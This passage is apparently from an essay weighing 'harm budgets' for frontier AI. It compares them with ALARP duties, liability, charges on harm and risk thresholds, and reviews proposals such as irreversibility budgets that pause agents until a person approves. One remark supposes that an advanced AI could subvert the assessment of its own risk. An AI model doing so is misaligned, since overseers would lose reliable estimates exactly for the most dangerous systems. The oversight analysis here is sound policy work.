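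A list would show that a limit had been raised but would not prevent the increase. The turtle caps lasted as long as they did because NMFS could not change them freely. The Endangered Species Act required a scientific opinion on whether the fishery endangered each species, and outsiders could challenge that opinion in court. The 2019 opinion made the leatherback cap a condition of keeping the fishery open, so the Council's request to remove the cap also calls for changing the opinion.

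A law on harm budgets could copy this arrangement. A developer or regulator that wanted a larger budget would need a published finding from a separate body, and people at risk could challenge that finding. The law could also delay any increase until the next window, so nobody could raise the limit to avoid a shutdown already due. An emergency exception would be hard to refuse if, for instance, hospitals depended on the model, but it could cover only those users.

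Insurance would give someone outside the developer a financial reason to resist raising the limit. An insurer covering a year of losses from a model could make the cover depend on the budget and require its consent to any change. This incentive works only up to the maximum the insurer has agreed to pay. If that is $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $500 million disaster as in a $50 billion one, so it has little reason to care about the difference. Insurers also compete for customers, so a developer could look for one with looser terms.

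Auditors could serve the same purpose as the observers on the boats. They would need access to the developer's records throughout the year, because an auditor who arrives in December and reads only the current rules can't see how the charging rule changed in June. Someone other than the developer should choose them. If the developer could dismiss an auditor for recording too many charges, the auditor would be under much the same pressure as the rule-maker.

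### Refills and the rush before a reset

The turtle caps reset on January 1, in the middle of the swordfish season. As with the restaurant's calendar month, the fleet could catch 15 leatherbacks in December and another 15 in January without triggering a closure.

An approaching reset also affects when developers release models. A developer with $40 million of a $100 million annual budget left in December has a reason to release a risky model before the allowance expires. One with $2 million left has a reason to wait until January, even if its new model is safer than the one in service. A rolling window removes the fixed date, but a developer that knows when an old loss will drop out of the count can still plan a release for the following day.

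Letting developers carry over unused allowance would reduce the December rush but raise the total harm allowed the next year. If the $40 million carried over in full, the developer could cause $140 million of harm that year. A regulator might let developers carry over a quarter of the unused amount, which would keep some of the reward for restraint and limit the next year's harm to $110 million.

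Overspending can also carry over into the next year, though it does not always. The loggerhead cap was exceeded by three in 2019 and stayed at 17 for 2020. The trip limits are stricter, since a boat that reaches one twice has a tighter limit for all of the next year. An AI developer could similarly subtract any overspending from its next budget, so that $130 million of harm this year leaves $70 million for the next. The developer would then gain nothing by letting harm continue through December after the budget ran out.

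Refilling the budget in full every year makes sense only if whatever bears the harm has recovered or can take the same amount again. If the leatherback population keeps falling by 6.1% a year, it will be little more than half its present size in ten years, and a cap of 16 will let the fleet catch nearly twice as large a share of it. A regulator could instead make part of the refill depend on repairs. In the example with three triggers, the developer would start January with a small allowance and receive the rest after an outside tester confirmed that the criminals' way around the safeguards no longer worked.

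## The case for and against harm budgets for frontier AI

The argument for giving frontier developers a harm budget has five premises:

1. Harm accumulates across releases and uses.
2. Checks on single decisions miss the total.
3. Somebody can estimate the charges well enough to guide action.
4. Somebody can enforce an exhaustion rule.
5. A budget does better than the alternatives.

Harm accumulates when each use of a model can hurt someone new, though a model adds less harm if the crimes would have happened with another model anyway. Checking decisions one at a time misses the total harm unless someone adds up the results, and developers' frameworks set no limit to compare that total with. Estimates are probably good enough for frequent harms that victims report, such as fraud, but for pandemics or loss of control they could be wrong by orders of magnitude. An outside authority could enforce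 a rule for when the budget runs out on a hosted model, but nobody can enforce one on copies of an open-weight model.

The comparison with the alternatives is harder to settle. A budget also faces moral objections that would remain even if all five premises were true.

A hypothetical AI agent pays bills for 500,000 small firms. Its routine mistakes and successful frauds against it cost $60 million a year. There is also a 0.1% chance each year that criminals will exploit a flaw to empty all the firms' accounts at once, which would cost $20 billion. That risk adds $20 million of expected harm, for a total of $80 million a year. A regulator has given the developer a budget of $100 million in expected harm a year.

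### A licence to cause harm

Suppose a safeguard that costs $15 million a year would remove the flaw and prevent $20 million of expected harm. The developer is already within its budget, so the budget gives it no reason to buy the safeguard. The developer may even come to feel entitled to use the allowance, especially if a regulator approved the figure.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) answers a similar objection to its own framework, which scores a language-model system by the value it delivers minus its costs, including expected harm. The paper says that "a score is not a license" and that a good score shows only that the operator has written down its assumptions about harm, so that others can challenge them. The same is true of a published budget, but publication alone won't make the developer buy the safeguard.

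British safety law takes a more practical approach by requiring employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even if the risks are already below a set limit. The Court of Appeal explained the test in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about an unsecured road in a mine. An employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert.

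The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the rule, gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't.

The bill-paying developer would have to buy the $15 million safeguard, because it prevents $20 million of harm. It might have to buy it even at $30 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the safeguard at that price, but ALARP requires it unless the cost grossly exceeds the benefit. If the regulator drew the line at three times the benefit, the developer would have to pay up to $60 million.

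HSE has no formula for deciding when a safety measure's cost is too far out of proportion to its benefit. The greater the risk, the more the cost can exceed the benefit before HSE accepts leaving the measure out, and HSE gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. It doesn't accept a particular company's inability to afford a measure as a reason to omit it. It also expects employers to look at the whole risk rather than just "a slice of time", which suits an activity whose harm accumulates.

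#### Joining the two rules

A regulator could require the developer to stay within the $100 million harm budget and also, under ALARP, to adopt every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. The budget would cap total harm, which could otherwise keep growing as the developer added customers, even with every reasonable safeguard in place. ALARP would require the developer to adopt those safeguards even if it was already within the budget.

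The regulator shouldn't automatically cut the budget each time the developer reduces expected harm. If the safeguard reduced expected harm to $60 million and the next budget fell to match, the developer would lose its room to grow because it had been careful. HSE similarly rejects the idea that ALARP means continually raising standards.

In most British workplaces, inspectors decide what is reasonably practicable by looking at established good practice, but frontier AI has little of it. HSE warns that a high standard adopted by a few employers isn't automatically the legal standard, and that a practice universal in an industry may not be good enough. A regulator therefore couldn't set a standard just by copying the most careful developer or the average one.

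#### Complaints about the rule

The UK government has criticised how ALARP is applied in the nuclear industry, which is best known for using it. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) argues that a culture of risk aversion has taken the principle beyond what is proportionate. One of its examples is the regulator's target for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, 0.02 millisieverts a year, which is less than 1% of the 2.6 millisieverts the average person in the UK receives from all sources. The government thinks such targets lead regulators to demand expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

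Lawyers also dispute the gross disproportion test. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a judge in *Baker v Quantum* called it an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the law, and a government taskforce wants to replace it with a plain test of proportion. The government instead intends to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September 2026.

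The duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is vague enough to be applied too strictly or too loosely. If the complaints are right, British nuclear regulators have applied it too strictly. An AI developer that judged its own safeguards would probably apply it too loosely, so an ALARP duty for AI would need an outside judge.

### People who never agreed to the risk

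The firms in the example chose to use the agent, but their employees, who won't get paid if the accounts are emptied, did not. The developer earns money from the service, while an employee may bear the risk and get nothing for it.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. If any chance of harm violates rights, nobody may drive past a pedestrian. Allowing small chances requires a threshold, and Nozick saw no principled way for a theory of natural rights to set one. A harm budget sets such a threshold, but for a whole population rather than for each person in it.

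Sven Ove Hansson proposes a different test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, then allows an exception if the risk belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A net benefit to society as a whole isn't enough. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most people are both at different times, and nearly everyone benefits from deliveries and ambulances. An employee who also uses AI and gets cheaper goods because of it might be part of such a system. Someone whose hospital closes after an AI-assisted attack, in a country where few people can use AI, probably isn't.

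#### Before and after the harm

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) holds that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. On this view, called contractualism, we compare the complaints of individuals and don't add up small benefits to many people. Contractualists disagree about what the view implies for risk.

Suppose an AI assistant saves each of 50 million people 20 hours a year and gives each a one-in-a-million chance of dying from its bad advice. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argues that we should compare each person's prospects beforehand when judging risks like this. It may be reasonable to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death to save 20 hours, since people accept larger risks for smaller benefits when they take a long drive.

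Sophia Reibetanz argues in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998) that if we know somebody will be harmed, we should give that person's complaint its full weight, even if we can't yet name them. About 50 people will die here each year so that others can save some time, and none of the survivors gains anything comparable to what those 50 lose.

Reibetanz's view is hard to apply consistently because it seems to rule out many ordinary activities that are almost certain to kill someone in a large population. Frick's view is less restrictive, but it justifies the risk only to people whose own prospects improve, so the developer can't use it to justify the risk to people who bear it and don't use the assistant.

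#### Limits for each group

Raising or lowering a single total wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose the bill-paying agent is later sold to 10 million households, and the budget allows an average fraud rate of 1% a year. If one million older customers have a 6.4% chance of being defrauded and everyone else has a 0.4% chance, the average is 1%, which is within the budget.

Abbas and colleagues argue that limits on severe harm should hold for each affected group, and for both low-revenue and high-revenue requests. They also want operators to count damage to everyone, not just what the operator might have to pay, because otherwise a system can look efficient when the people it harms are cheap to compensate. When damage falls on people who didn't accept the risk, Abbas and colleagues would by default cap its probability instead of letting the operator trade it against benefits.

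Group limits would make a budget fairer, but they don't amount to consent. A legislature that sets the budget can speak for its own citizens, but not for foreigners or future generations. Defenders of budgets can fairly reply that developers already impose these risks without consent and without stating a total. Publishing a total would at least let people object to it before the harm occurs.

### Extinction and other permanent losses

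A restaurant can reasonably budget for broken glasses because it can buy more. Some people object that no one may include a risk of human extinction in a harm budget, however small the risk.

A harm budget that counts only expected deaths measures extinction risk badly, because it leaves out future generations. It would count a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people the same as the certain loss of 8,000 lives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war also ends all future generations.

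One reply is that refusing to state a limit doesn't eliminate the risk. If a harm budget counts risk, setting it at zero would forbid any deployment with an estimated chance of extinction above zero.

The objector could instead tolerate very small risks and forbid any single action whose risk exceeds a limit. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith point out in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that two actions can each fall below such a limit while together exceeding it, so the rule permits each action but forbids doing both. The obvious fix is to limit the total risk, which means the objector is using a budget after all.

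That reply supports a limit on total extinction risk, but one very different from the budget for the bill-paying agent. The limit could never refill, because an allowance of 0.1% a year would add up to a 9.5% chance of extinction over a century. It would also have to track risk rather than actual harm, since nobody would be left to record an extinction. And developers shouldn't be able to offset extinction risk with benefits or with unused allowance for fraud.

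It is doubtful that anybody could keep such an account. Collman and colleagues point out that in mature fields of risk assessment, the worst case falls far short of extinction and the system being assessed can't subvert the assessment. An advanced AI system might subvert its assessment, in which case the estimate of harm charged to the budget would be least reliable for the most dangerous models.

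#### The value of waiting

Smaller losses can be permanent too. Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or test the model for another year. The model has an 80% chance of being safe. Publishing now would bring $100 million of benefits if the model is safe and cause a net loss of $300 million if it is dangerous.

expected value of publishing now = 0.8 × $100 million − 0.2 × $300 million = $20 million

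Suppose the tests would settle whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefits of a safe model to $90 million. The developer would publish only if the model proved safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × $90 million, or $72 million. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point that expecting to learn more is an extra reason to put off a step we can't undo.

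A budget that charged only the $60 million expected loss would permit the release today if it had that much left. To discourage releasing now, it would also have to charge for the lost chance to learn, which is the $52 million difference between waiting and releasing now.

### The alternatives

The same bill-paying agent shows how a budget compares with the alternatives. In the second year, its customer base doubles to one million firms. Routine harm rises to $120 million, and the harm from a possible disaster rises to $40 billion. Without the safeguard, the chance of the disaster is still 0.1%, so total expected harm is $160 million.

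| Rule | Does the developer buy the $15 million safeguard in the first year? | What happens when customers double? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold of 0.2% a year | No, because the agent already passes | Nothing |
| Safety case | Only if reviewers insist on it | A new review, if the case set a limit on customers |
| Liability | No, because it would save the developer only about $5 million | The developer pays more for routine harm, but no more for a disaster |
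| Charge on expected harm | Yes, because it saves $20 million | The yearly charge doubles from $60 million to $120 million |
| Budget of $100 million | No, because the agent is within budget | The budget runs out in mid-August |
| Budget with an ALARP duty | Yes | The budget runs out at the end of October |

#### Thresholds

A threshold is the easiest of these rules to apply. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, academics and civil society should help set thresholds for intolerable risk, because companies shouldn't decide alone what is safe enough for everyone. It also recommends leaving a margin of safety and being prepared to refuse a release.

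Independent thresholds would fix the problem of who decides. They wouldn't catch the growth of the bill-paying agent unless they were based on the size of the loss or the number of customers. But if the agent had a 5% chance of causing the disaster, a threshold would stop it on the first day, whatever else the developer had released. So a budget works better alongside a threshold than in place of one.

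#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that criminals can't reach more than a few accounts at once, citing test results and the system's design. Reviewers can challenge each step and might find a flaw that wouldn't be visible from an expected-harm figure of $20 million.

Safety cases can also turn into paperwork. The UK government says those in the nuclear industry are excessively detailed and serve mainly for regulatory compliance. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) calls for a return to safety cases that operators themselves use.

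A safety case normally covers one system, so someone still has to add up the risks that remain across many accepted cases. A harm budget could be used to track that total, with each safety case providing evidence of how much of the allowance its system uses.

#### Liability and insurance

If courts make developers pay for the harm their AI agents cause, developers have a reason to reduce routine losses even without a harm budget. Victims also get compensation, which neither a threshold nor a budget provides. But liability works only if victims can show that the agent caused their loss.

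Liability fails for a $20 billion disaster if the developer is worth only $5 billion, because the developer can't pay for all the harm. Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper of that name. If the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening, the expected harm is $20 million, but the expected cost to the developer's owners is $5 million. That cost stays the same if the possible harm doubles to $40 billion.

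Compulsory insurance would help up to the insured amount. US law caps the liability of nuclear operators at the insurance available to the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cap makes quick compensation possible but does not limit the harm an accident could do.

Negligence law can demand more than an industry's normal practice. In 1932 a US court found a tugboat's owners at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A court might similarly fault an AI developer for omitting a cheap safeguard that its rivals also omit. But courts usually act after the damage is done. The European Union considered a special liability law for AI and abandoned it in early 2025.

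#### A charge per unit of risk

A regulator could instead charge the developer $1 in advance for every $1 of expected harm. Without the safeguard, the developer would pay $80 million in the first year, so it would buy the safeguard to bring the charge down to $60 million. This incentive would work even if the developer didn't have $20 billion. Unlike a budget, the charge rewards every reduction in risk, however low the total already is.

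The charge doesn't limit total harm. If the agent earned $500 million in the second year, the developer could pay $120 million and keep running the agent. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the effects of the extra harm, which economists have studied for pollution.

### Prices and quantities

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares a regulator that charges for harm with one that limits its amount. If the regulator knows exactly what it costs companies to avoid harm, the two methods give the same result. Weitzman asked which is better when the regulator has to set the charge or limit before it knows those costs.

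Suppose the regulator wants developers to avoid 50 units of harm a year. It expects the first unit to cost them $1 million to avoid and each further unit to cost $1 million more than the last, so the fiftieth costs $50 million. It can order them to avoid 50 units, or charge them $50 million for every unit they don't avoid.

Avoiding each unit then costs $10 million more than the regulator expected. Under the charge, developers avoid only 40 units, because paying the charge is cheaper than avoiding more. Under the order, they still avoid 50, but at greater expense. Which outcome is better depends on how much more damage each additional unit of harm does than the one before.

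| How steeply damage rises | Best number of units to avoid | Loss from the order | Loss from the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million more per unit | 48 | $10 million | $160 million |
| $0.25 million more per unit | 42 | $40 million | $2.5 million |

The losses are measured against the best number of units. When damage rises steeply, the ten extra units allowed by the charge are very harmful. When it rises gently, they do little additional damage, and the order wastes money by preventing them. If C is the rise in the cost of avoiding each further unit, D is the rise in the damage from each further unit, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, then:

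average advantage of the charge = σ² × (C − D) ÷ (2 × C²)

The charge is better when C is larger than D, and the fixed amount is better when D is larger. A harm budget is a fixed amount, so the result favours a budget for harms that overwhelm the people who deal with them. If hackers shut down one hospital, ambulances can go to the next, but if they shut down ten in the same region, there may be nowhere to take patients.

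Weitzman's result can favour a charge over a budget even for a very large disaster, because it depends on how quickly the harm added by each increase in risk grows, not on the size of the disaster. Raising the chance of the $20 billion theft from 0.1% to 0.2% adds $20 million of expected harm, and raising it from 0.2% to 0.3% adds another $20 million. Each increase adds the same expected harm, so D is zero and the formula favours a charge. The case for capping such a risk therefore needs a different basis, such as the view that nobody may buy the right to impose it.

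A regulator can combine charges and permits, which Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976) can work better than either alone. For example, a developer could pay for each dollar of expected harm up to a limit of $100 million and then have to stop. The charge would give it a reason to reduce expected harm even below the limit, and the limit would give the public some protection if the charge turned out to be too low.

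### Who has proposed budgets for AI

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's irreversibility budget and Chen's tolls are two of several recent proposals. Most of the others also cover one system or a group of agents, and some that use the word "budget" keep no running total. Abbas and colleagues, for instance, cap the probability of severe harm per request, so the permitted harm grows with the number of requests. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) weights each failure by severity but divides by the number of requests, so the harm it permits also grows with use.

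#### The Delegation Risk framework

Ozzie Gooen, founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, is the main author of the Delegation Risk framework, a website on managing the risk of handing tasks to AI. According to its *About This Site* page, he wrote it in a few days with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude. The page describes the work as exploratory, its numbers as illustrative and its recommendations as untested in working systems.

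The Delegation Risk Framework calls a system's expected harm its delegation risk. The framework's *Quick Start* suggests budgets of $500 to $2,000 a month for internal tools whose mistakes are recoverable, and $10,000 to $50,000 a month for high-stakes autonomous systems. It leaves safety-critical systems to specialists. If a system's estimated delegation risk exceeds its budget, the designer adds checks or removes permissions until the estimate is within the budget.

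One example is a bot that answers employees' questions, with a harm budget of $1,000 a month. The listed failures include a 10% chance of a false answer costing $50 and a 1% chance of a leak costing $100. The expected costs of all the failures add up to $6.25, but the stated total is $156 a month. If $6.25 is the expected damage per question, the monthly total would be $156 for 25 questions and $6,250 for 1,000, more than six times the budget. The example doesn't include the number of questions per month, which determines whether the bot is within its budget.

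The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting* proposes combining Euler allocation from finance with safety levels from engineering and payments that reward honest reporting. It identifies verification as the weakest part of this approach, because tests of AI have neither the guarantees of a mathematical proof nor the track record of industrial safety audits.

#### Military agents

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget for military AI agents. Each action an agent takes through its software tools has a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (irreversible). A commander sets the budget for each mission. When the total score reaches the budget, the agent has to pause until a person authorises it to continue.

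In Sahoo's hypothetical scenario, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5.0 units, and the group shares a budget of 25.0. The individual budgets total 40, so the shared budget stops the group once the drones have used an average of just over 3 units each. This shared limit catches many small steps that together commit a force to something nobody approved.

The scores measure how irreversible an action is, up to a maximum of 1, regardless of how many people the action kills. Sahoo's example of a fully irreversible action is transmitting permission to release a weapon. Under the budget alone, one agent could do that five times before it had to pause. The proposal has other safeguards, but Sahoo says its measures still need calibration with real data. He also warns that an enemy could trigger the restrictions to make the agents useless.

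#### Agents that create other agents

Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, considers agents that create helper agents, which may create helpers of their own. They all share one budget, and the software subtracts from it only when it gives an agent the power to do something irreversible. Exploring inside a sealed test environment uses none of the budget. Wang proves that if each deduction is at least as large as the true chance of catastrophe from granting that power, the chance of any catastrophe can't exceed the starting budget, even if the agents' failures are related.

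The charge for a request has to reflect how the agent chose it, because a charge that is right on average can still understate the risk. Suppose half of all requests for a given power are harmless and each of the rest has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average charge is then 0.1%, and a budget of 1% covers ten requests. But if agents tend to refer the difficult cases, all ten could be dangerous, and the total risk would be about 2%.

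Wang also calculates the total risk without a budget when each agent with such power can pass it on to helpers. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and passes the power to an average of 0.5 helpers, the total risk is about 0.2%. If the average is more than one, the chain may never end, and making each agent safer can't bring the total risk close to zero. Wang tested these ideas only on artificial examples.

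#### Budgets for frontier models

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, come closest to a harm budget for frontier developers. They observe that "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively". In the "risk budget" approach they describe, a developer estimates the chance and size of a harm, then chooses the cheapest safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level. They think the alternative, in which a regulator requires particular safeguards whatever they cost, might be better while the science is young or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost and risk.

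However, their risk budget limits each system separately, so ten systems could each use the full amount. They want governments to understand the overall risk but don't propose a fixed total for it.

### Arguments against numerical limits

Caputo and colleagues favour a quantitative approach to cyberattacks, where there are records to learn from and small incidents are likely to come before large ones. For some other dangers, they consider the margin of error unacceptably large, and harms to fundamental rights or to the quality of public information may not be measurable at all. In these cases, they would describe a set of harmful scenarios in advance and tighten the rules as parts of a scenario begin to happen.

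Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that a forecaster needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for extinction from AI. They think the resulting estimates are personal judgements expressed as numbers, which governments shouldn't use to justify costly restrictions. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't use a low estimate to justify a release.

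Their argument is strong against an extinction budget that automatically permits or blocks releases. It is much weaker against a budget for the routine losses caused by the bill-paying agent, because the developer can compare last year's estimate with what customers lost.
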